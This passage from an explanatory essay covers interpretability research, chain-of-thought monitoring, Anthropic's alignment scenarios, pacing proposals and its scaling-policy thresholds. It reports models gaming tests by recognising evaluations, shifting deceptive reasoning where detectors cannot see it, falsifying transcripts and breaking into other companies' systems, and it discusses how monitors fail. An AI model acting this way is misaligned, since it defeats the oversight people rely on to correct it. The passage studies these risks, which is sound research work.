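All these uses require models to represent concepts in a form that people can recover. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. By those figures, Anthropic had found at most 3% of the model's features. The usual explanation for the difficulty is superposition, in which a network mixes many concepts together so that it can represent more of them than it has neurons.

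Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined the open language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. About 90% of these responses had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained mysterious. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found 1.7% of neurons interpretable. If the new estimate holds up, researchers may be able to study networks without first untangling them. But Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job. Even if researchers knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to work out what millions of them do together.

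The methods must also improve faster than the models. Natural language autoencoders already work on a frontier model, which is encouraging, but they explain one activation at a time, and the worst incidents of 2026 unfolded over thousands of steps. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) said most existing techniques struggle with agents, complex environments and long chains of reasoning.

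After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, Henry (2026) searched the outside investigators' 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page one for *Unread, Not Unreadable*, and found that neither used the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". The investigators could not even question the main model afterwards. Anthropic has made more use of its interpretability tools. Its interpretability team has put significant effort into finding the causes of Claude's own break-ins, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

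These strategies also depend on training not pushing models towards computation that the tools cannot read. If a developer penalises a model whenever a detector finds a deceptive thought, training can remove the thought or move it somewhere the detector does not cover, and both changes earn the same score. Developers can reduce this danger by using the detector only to choose between training methods, but this still selects for models that pass the detector, only more slowly. The Alignment Research Center's plan is especially exposed to this danger because its last step trains the model directly against the estimate.

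### Written reasoning that stays readable

Today's models offer an easier source of evidence. They usually write out their reasoning in ordinary language before acting, and another model can read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intent. In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere called this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity in a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025).

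A model can do only so much work internally before it has to write something down, so a hard enough task forces some of its reasoning into text. Developers could accidentally lose this opportunity to monitor a model's reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists two possible causes: a change in what training rewards, or a new architecture that reasons without words. It proposes tracking how easily a reader can follow the text and how much of the necessary reasoning the text contains.

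Events in 2026 showed how useful readable reasoning can be. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, which Henry quotes, OpenAI estimates that its current monitor for written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running at the time. But written reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as the agents' falsified transcripts and the Mythos 5 incident showed.

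The newest models put less of their important reasoning in writing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

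*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that a formal safety argument based on written reasoning must establish that models will keep reasoning in text a monitor can follow, and that they cannot cause a catastrophe with whatever thinking they can do silently. Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra do not break either condition outright, but both conditions are getting harder to meet. Plans that relied on readable reasoning as a substitute for interpretability will need interpretability sooner than expected.

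### Full understanding or useful fragments

Some of the strongest doubts about interpretability come from its own researchers. Neel Nanda, who works on it at Google DeepMind, once believed that it was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but rejects that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Supporters of the view argue that a deceptive AI can fake its answers but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Nanda replies that interpretability also fails the standard this argument sets for behavioural tests. Its tools miss things, researchers have no correct answers to check the results against, and much of a model may consist of messy special cases that resist explanation. A capable AI might also learn to arrange its computation so that a particular tool fails.

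The most serious problem is proving a negative. Finding a mechanism for deception is informative, but a researcher who finds none may have looked in the wrong place. Nanda doubts that any current line of research, on internals or on behaviour, will make safeguards for superintelligence highly reliable, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing catastrophe. He would still use interpretability as one layer of defence, because it may fail in different cases from the other layers.

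One ingenious reply in the discussion of Nanda's post was that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever was hiding in the rest. The answer was that no explanation so far had covered more than about 20 to 50% of the tiny part of a model it set out to explain. For now, the reply doesn't refute Nanda's argument, though it would be more interesting if Cammarata's results hold.

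By December 2025 Google DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* it regrets measuring progress by reconstruction error for so long. It had expected detectors built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team now chooses a practical task, such as uncovering a hidden goal that colleagues have trained into a model, and tries the simplest method first. Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey says it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

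Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares it to using a proper debugger instead of scattering print statements through a program and guessing. Gao's main argument is that real understanding is more likely to carry over to future AI than a fix that works for unknown reasons, which may stop working without warning when AI changes. Gao also says that progress is measurable. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team has explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models built from scratch to be easier to read.

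Gao also concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. The near-term goal he describes is a fully interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018. Others worry that scoring methods on practical usefulness will end the pursuit of understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum critique, argues that natural language autoencoders provide neither usefulness nor understanding, since nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the model that writes the description may fabricate it.

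Much of this dispute is about timing, and either side could have the better plan without the other being wrong about the science. DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and particularly values the next two to five. If AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, human effort alone will not get from GPT-1 to frontier models in time, and Gao's ambitious programme would need AI to do most of the work. If that happens around 2050, the practical methods may be obsolete long before they are needed, and Gao's programme looks much better.

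### Interpretability in pre-release assessments

The practical approach has already had one striking success. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% in Anthropic's alignment tests. The model had become good at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. As Google DeepMind recounts, Lindsey's team used a single contrasting pair of prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, then subtracted it. The measured rate rose to roughly 8%. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested and could have had side effects.

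In 2026 Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its assessment of Opus 4.6 before release. The autoencoders revealed cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not write this down. Such a belief can't be confirmed directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the autoencoders' descriptions varied as expected. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often when researchers made the tests more realistic. In the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the tool picked up unwritten reasoning about grading during training, the sort of thought that could expose a reward-seeking model.

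The researchers also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents found the root cause more often than agents without the tool, and could do so without seeing the training data that had produced the fault.

This is progress for audits and debugging, but the assessment of Opus 4.6 did not uncover the January break-in by an early version of that model.

### When the scan finds nothing

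Interpretability would still have some value if models' internals stayed partly unreadable. It would remain almost as useful for debugging, since researchers can check a suggested cause by other means. Simple probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise one known pattern in the activations, could also serve as alarms that take little compute to run. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a boring technique that actually works. An audit that catches some bad aims is worth having if there are other safeguards, but partial success is of almost no use to a plan that needs proof of a model's good intentions.

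The harm an incomplete tool does depends on what people conclude from a clean result. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models have a hidden aim, and that a scan detects 80% of those aims and never raises a false alarm. It catches 16 models. Of the 84 that pass, 4 have a hidden aim, or about 5%. If the scan detects only 20%, then 16 of the 96 models that pass have one, or about 17%. A developer who believes the scan detects 80% of hidden aims when it detects only 20% will underestimate the risk from a model that passes by a factor of more than three, and may give that model more access than it would have had without a scan.

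Retraining a model until the scan comes back clean makes the error worse, because it leaves the faults that the scan misses. The detection rate therefore falls with each attempt, even though the tool is the same. Researchers can estimate the rate by planting known faults, as Anthropic's red team did. But models with planted faults usually haven't been trained against the detector, so the estimate is likely to be too high for a model that has.

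## What Anthropic planned for easy, hard and impossible alignment

Anthropic planned early for the possibility that its safety methods, including interpretability, would not be enough. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts possible futures into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios according to how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, and also distinguishes some finer grades.

| Scenario | How hard alignment is | What Anthropic planned to do |
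|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | The methods of 2023 are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce near-term harms and perhaps help governments with wider disruption |
| Intermediate, "medium-easy" | Steady improvement of those methods makes a lot of progress | Keep refining techniques such as Constitutional AI |
| Intermediate, "medium-hard" | Refinement is probably not enough | Rely on interpretability as the best bet |
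| "Near-pessimistic" | Nobody can yet make advanced AI safe, but research might find a way | Direct collective effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime |
| Pessimistic | The problem is essentially unsolvable | Gather evidence of this and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions prevent dangerous AI |

Anthropic named the near-pessimistic case but did not define it, so the description here is inferred from the response Anthropic planned. The main methods in 2023 were reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles.

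### Why the plan aimed at the middle

Anthropic called its plan a portfolio approach. Its research was to produce better techniques for making AI safe and better ways to measure how safe a given model is. The techniques help most in intermediate scenarios, because in optimistic ones a catastrophe is unlikely whatever Anthropic does, and in pessimistic ones no technique works. The measurements are meant as a safeguard. If the techniques fail, Anthropic can use the measurements to convince everyone else that they have failed.

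It is sensible to divide a research budget among easy, hard and impossible alignment, but a company must either train a more capable model or not. When Anthropic staff discussed the plan on an online forum, one critic objected that the best actions for different scenarios conflict. Building ever stronger models does little harm if alignment is easy but is very risky if alignment is nearly impossible.

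Anthropic wanted to build frontier models partly to study failures that weaker models lack. It also expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could prove it. The company therefore had a reason to build frontier models in every scenario until it raised the alarm. A critic noticed this too, and complained that Anthropic had said little about how the alarm would work and had made no binding commitments about it.

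### The missing probabilities

Anthropic did not say how likely it thought each scenario was. When a forum reader asked, an Anthropic employee declined to give an official distribution but said that views inside the company averaged out to roughly even odds across the range of scenarios, with almost no evidence to shift them. The employee called a chance of about 33% for the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying" and said nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario.

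The same employee said that Anthropic's research was then in some ways more invested in the optimistic scenarios. Progress was easier to make there, such as raising the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 30%. The employee also thought simple methods were worth trying first because in many pessimistic scenarios they seem to work and then fail, and researchers can study that failure only once they have the methods.

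Critics found it too convenient to treat every scenario as about equally likely, because the company could then answer an objection based on one scenario by pointing to another. A different commenter argued that when several developers guess at the same unknown, some will be too optimistic by chance, even if their estimates are reasonable on average. Those developers will be the most willing to press ahead, so the industry's pace will reflect its most optimistic guess.

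If Anthropic had published its odds for each scenario, outsiders could have worked out how much added risk it was accepting in the pessimistic scenario in exchange for gains in the others. They could also have checked later whether it had changed its mind, though publishing the odds would not have made its guess more accurate.

### What would set off the alarm

The plan depends on Anthropic knowing which scenario it is in. Anthropic admitted that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes even very hard tests might be aligned or might be pretending to be. Anthropic thought that telling these cases apart would be "merely very difficult" with interpretability and nearly impossible without it.

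An invented example shows how little a good test result helps. Suppose the three scenarios start with equal odds. In the optimistic one, models always pass the tests because they are aligned. In the pessimistic one, they always pass because they are good at deceiving the testers. In the intermediate one, they pass half the time. Then:

Chance of a pass: ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 1 = 5/6

Chance of the pessimistic scenario, given a pass: ⅓ ÷ 5/6 = 40%

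The pass raises the chance of the worst case from 33% to 40%, because it is mainly evidence against the middle case. The effect is weaker in practice, since models in some pessimistic futures would fail visibly. But if deceptive and aligned models pass equally often, more passes won't help tell them apart.

Failures are more informative. The break-ins of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a future in which the methods of 2023 were nearly enough. They are much less useful for distinguishing the intermediate scenarios from the pessimistic ones, since models would break into other companies' systems whether developers could eventually fix the fault or no fix would last. Distinguishing those scenarios would take a long record of whether fixes hold as models become more capable.

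Sudden changes in models may leave too little time to build such a record. In 2023, Anthropic staff called abrupt changes in safety very possible but expected some continuity, because even the sudden changes they had seen tended to happen over a roughly tenfold increase in computing power. The critic wanted developers to stop and learn exactly how new abilities had emerged between generations, using simple cases such as the sudden ability to add three-digit numbers. In 2026, a commenter called this a missed opportunity. The next jump in ability will probably be too vague to measure as precisely.

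Anthropic named one key indicator for raising the alarm, the failure of its own safety techniques, but did not say how many failures would count or over what period. It said the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, so it should always act as if it might be in a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. This rule is demanding if taken literally, because nobody can yet produce that evidence for a frontier model. Anthropic still went on training more capable models. It had also promised outside evaluation and public limits on development, which it later wrote into its Responsible Scaling Policy.

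Anthropic's own leaders would make the judgement first, because they see the evidence before anyone else, and their company loses most if they act on it. Commercial pressure matters much more when the evidence is ambiguous than when it is overwhelming, and Anthropic expected the evidence to be ambiguous in the worst futures.

### The move towards slowing down

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips were not enough, though they had felt like all that was possible. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he thought every developer should treat as if it had happened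 to them.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.

2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.

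3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

On 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes most of the proposals. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block both their release and their internal use. The evaluators inside companies would become compulsory. A "speed limit" would stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement, and another rule would moderate the pace of the whole industry. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter summary, the industry-wide rule would block training or deployment if a model's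 abilities passed a threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

Anthropic also took some steps on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, and that it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve later models. Parekh notes that safety and security researchers may use the model during that time. Anthropic is moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work, including some senior leaders of its capabilities research, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent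 commitments.

### Which of the 2023 scenarios this resembles

The essays seem closest to the hard end of the intermediate range in the 2023 scenarios, though any match is an inference. Amodei still believes that developers can build AI safely and, with the right choices, make the risks "very small". But Anthropic now wants more than the medium-hard plan of relying on interpretability, though not the near-pessimistic plan of halting progress, since Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

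Amodei gives three reasons for not pausing: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. Only the third depends on how hard alignment is, which is what Anthropic based its response on in its 2023 plan. In a near-pessimistic scenario, continuing would be no safer just because a pause was infeasible.

The 2023 scenarios also leave out how much time researchers have. Anthropic now expects to have less time, so it could have moved towards the pessimistic end without much changing its view of how hard alignment is.

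The condition for stopping is still vague. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible, "we would stop", but he does not say what would convince it. In 2023 the company meant to take the worst scenarios seriously until it had evidence against them, whereas now it will stop once it is convinced that one of them is true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's strategy of leading the field and getting rivals to copy its good practices makes sense only if this is true. Rivals may also respond by racing, and Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

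Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, is less reassuring than Amodei. His personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years was more than 10%, as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported after a colleague's resignation in September. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, Hubinger considers current models low-risk but worries about superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement. He said Anthropic had not found a way to align such a system and was not clearly on course to find one.

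These judgements are consistent because one is about today's models and the other is about their successors. They also fit Anthropic's 2023 view that early good behaviour could be misleading. Even if Hubinger is right about current models, that should only slightly lower anyone's estimate of the later risk.

### How much time it buys

In September, Amodei thought that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent them on alignment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the loss of human control. Under the new measures, a 14-day wait after each generation would add 84 days in total, which he considers pitifully little.

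Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. If there are six generations, as Häggström assumes, that would add about 12 to 18 months in total, which is close to what Amodei asked for. The voluntary wait adds less than three months. Both figures are probably too high, because developers can keep using the previous model to improve the next one while they wait, and Häggström suspects there will be fewer than six generations.

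The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 days to pressure from investors and competition. Stanton quotes Amodei as arguing that a single company's defection is enough to endanger the public, so only a law that binds everyone will work. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should delay doing so unconditionally. Amodei regards postponing the training run as a real sacrifice. In Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he calls six weeks "very substantial" given that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

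Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to punish every delay. Nobody has tested how they would react to the indefinite stop that the pessimistic plan would require.

### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to a company setting the terms on which society slows it down. He argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He adds that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

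Karpf also doubts that evaluators who work inside a company will stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that the government requires banks to have those supervisors, and that a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

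Part 2 partly answers this objection. Amodei now writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, and he wants the government to be able to overrule companies, including his own. But Congress has not passed such a law, and METR's evaluators work at Anthropic with the company's permission. Anthropic also decided how much of the evaluators' October evidence the public could see.

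## Company rules that tighten when a model becomes dangerous

Anthropic wrote the public limits it had promised in 2023 as if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, once a model reaches a stated capability. The company can carry on as usual while its models are weak, but it must say in advance what would make it act differently.

Until 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked in four steps. Anthropic named a capability threshold, such as the point at which a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It tested its models against the threshold. It set out the safeguards that a model past the threshold would need, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the safeguards were not ready,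 Anthropic would not train or release the model.

Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above, which cover the worst dangers, mostly undefined because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would need.

Anthropic also loosened some of its rules over time. According to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped relying on tests fixed in advance in October 2024, because they could miss new risks or raise false alarms. It also allowed more time between full assessments. Originally, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stricter safeguards, but Anthropic decided that this ability was less dangerous than it had thought and made it trigger only further evaluation. Each change had a sensible reason, but the company that learns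 most about a threshold by approaching it would also have to adopt the stricter safeguards if it crossed it.

### What had to go right

When Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0 in February, it reviewed how it had originally expected the policy to make the world safer. It had expected its own staff to build safeguards sooner if a launch depended on them, and rivals to copy the policy in what it called a race to the top. It had also expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Finally, it had expected that by the time models needed safeguards no company could build alone, governments would see the danger and help.

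This strategy therefore bets on a future in which dangers arrive one at a time, tests detect them, rivals follow the leader's example, and governments respond in time. It depends heavily on legibility, meaning how easily outsiders can see and agree that a danger has appeared or a threshold has been reached.

The first two expectations largely came true. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built increasingly accurate filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and switched them on in May 2025 at a reasonable cost to the company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's, and some companies built similar filters. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks.

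This success has limits. Anthropic is judging its own influence, and a rival can copy a policy's form without its strictness. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that many users getting past the filters posed a greater biological risk than a few employees stealing the model.

The other two expectations failed. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, with a "zone of ambiguity" around them. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end.

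Anthropic wasn't sure the safeguards were needed but applied them anyway. A company willing to be cautious can do this because a false alarm means only that it added some unnecessary filters. It is much harder to persuade a rival or a government to act on the same doubt, since they can reasonably ask why they should make large sacrifices when Anthropic itself isn't sure.

Federal action was slow too, as American policy moved towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for later models also began to look unattainable. RAND, a research organisation, defines security level SL5 as enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If Anthropic had required SL5 for its most capable models, its own rule could have forced it to stop indefinitely.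 It considered defining its policy's higher levels in a way that would make compliance easy, but decided that this would defeat their purpose and rewrote the policy before its models reached those levels.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Since February, Anthropic has separated its own plans, which it intends to follow regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.4 of its rules, in force since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that companies rely on so heavily that it could sabotage their work, and one concerns AI that automates research.

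The two sets of measures differ most at the last threshold. Anthropic recommends that any developer that reaches it make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and show that the model has not acquired dangerous goals. Since AI might by then be doing much of the analysis, the developer should consider whether its models have manipulated the evidence.

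Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically, become better than outside testers at finding ways around its own safeguards, and publish the results. It could do all of this work and still be unable to argue that the risk is contained.

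The company also publishes safety goals, which it grades itself against but doesn't treat as hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached one of these goals on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters. So the policy seems able to push staff to build safeguards even without the threat of a pause.

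Anthropic's promise to delay remains in an appendix and depends on what the company knows about its competitors. In the table below, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic has to know | What it promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
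| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it has done so |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

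The first row is a promise to spend lead time, the months or years by which one developer is ahead, on safety. The promise lasts only as long as the lead. If Anthropic is four months ahead and needs ten months to show that the risk is contained, it can resume development after four months or less, before finishing that work. The second row prevents Anthropic from being careless when the rest of the industry is careful, but Anthropic's rivals set the standard. The third row covers only improvements that take fairly few resources to copy.

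None of the rows requires a delay when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor, which is when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. The first row doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and the second doesn't apply because the competitor's safeguards are weak. The rows also don't apply if Anthropic can't tell how close or how careful its rivals are, and it admits that it will often lack this information. The first two rows also don't cover a model that could help with biological weapons but could not automate research, though Anthropic plans to keep at least its ASL-3 protections on such models.

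Anthropic might judge that AI companies together are creating a high level of risk, but want to continue partly because its rivals would create much of that risk anyway. It must still publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in situations the table does not cover. The company can still decide to race under these rules, but they make that decision more visible.

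If every leading company adopted rules like these, the outcome would depend on what the companies could verify about each other. Two developers might each be willing to hold back if the other did, but without good evidence that the other was doing so, both would press on, even if neither wanted to. In June, Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, and added that this was obviously not going to happen. Amodei's call in September for a slower industry was partly an attempt to make that happen.

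### The promise to stop alone

The obvious criticism is that Anthropic broke a promise. By Anthropic's own account, its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped this commitment before any model had forced it to choose between stopping and breaking its word. A promise to stop matters most when the company would rather continue, so anyone who trusted Anthropic because of the promise was relying on a commitment that Anthropic withdrew before it was needed.

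Anthropic replies that if one developer pauses alone, the world may become less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

Whether the reply works depends on how much a careful company improves its rivals' behaviour by staying in the race. Suppose that Anthropic's next model carries a 4% chance of catastrophe, a rival's carries 6%, and the two risks are independent. These numbers are invented. If Anthropic stops alone, the total risk is 6%. If it continues and the rival's risk does not change, the total is:

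1 − 0.96 × 0.94 = 9.8%

For continuing to be no riskier than stopping, Anthropic's research, example and lobbying would have to cut the rival's risk from 6% to about 2.1%. That is a large reduction to expect, though the required cut is smaller if Anthropic's own model is safer, and stopping could also make the rival more reckless. Knowing that a rival will continue is therefore not enough to decide whether Anthropic should. Any company that thinks it is more careful than the others can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

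If Anthropic would have abandoned the old promise under pressure, the change still helps outsiders, because they learn this now, while they can plan for it. But under the new version, they have to rely on evidence about rivals that Anthropic will usually have to judge in private.

### The threshold for automated research

The threshold for automated AI research was tested in practice in 2026. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles for reasons probably related to automation.

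Doubled progress means as much progress in one year as would normally take two. Anthropic gives an example in which a year of normal progress brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient:

Normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold progress

Two normal years in one: 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress

The threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects, over at least three generations of models, a pace at least double both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

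A July revision clarified that the threshold is not met if AI dramatically speeds up research but other factors hold overall progress steady. So if a chip shortage offset the gains from automation, AI could be doing most of the research without triggering the rule. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but admits that this has been hard to turn into a measurable test.

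### Measuring the pace

METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with too few participants and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report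 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

METR's November assessment used an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data are consistent with a pace well below or well above the threshold.

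Much of the evidence comes from models that outsiders cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could conclude that ability jumped once and then improved at the old rate. In Mowshowitz's view, newer internal models rule out that reading and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR has two possible explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the first explanation is right, Anthropic is less likely to have reached the threshold.

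The condition about automation is easier to satisfy, because the policy does not require AI to produce the whole doubling and METR's guess of about 80% is well over half. Chan and Huamani also report that METR found no bottleneck to further progress, which is relevant to the condition about greater acceleration to come.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra notes that doubling overall progress requires a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, if computing power still grows only threefold in a year, algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold improvement, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress must be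 two to three times as fast as before.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If their labour and the experiments matter about equally, their effective labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the necessary gain may by now be about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a similar speed-up of 12-fold, but Tadepalli distrusts that figure. On these assumptions, if AI has made researchers only twice as productive, it cannot by itself explain a doubling of overall progress, and other causes must account for much of the increase.

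Outsiders cannot settle the question because parts of METR's assessment are redacted. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but it makes any threshold of this kind hard for outsiders to check, because the details that would best show how AI is accelerating research could also help rivals accelerate theirs.

### What happened when Anthropic crossed it

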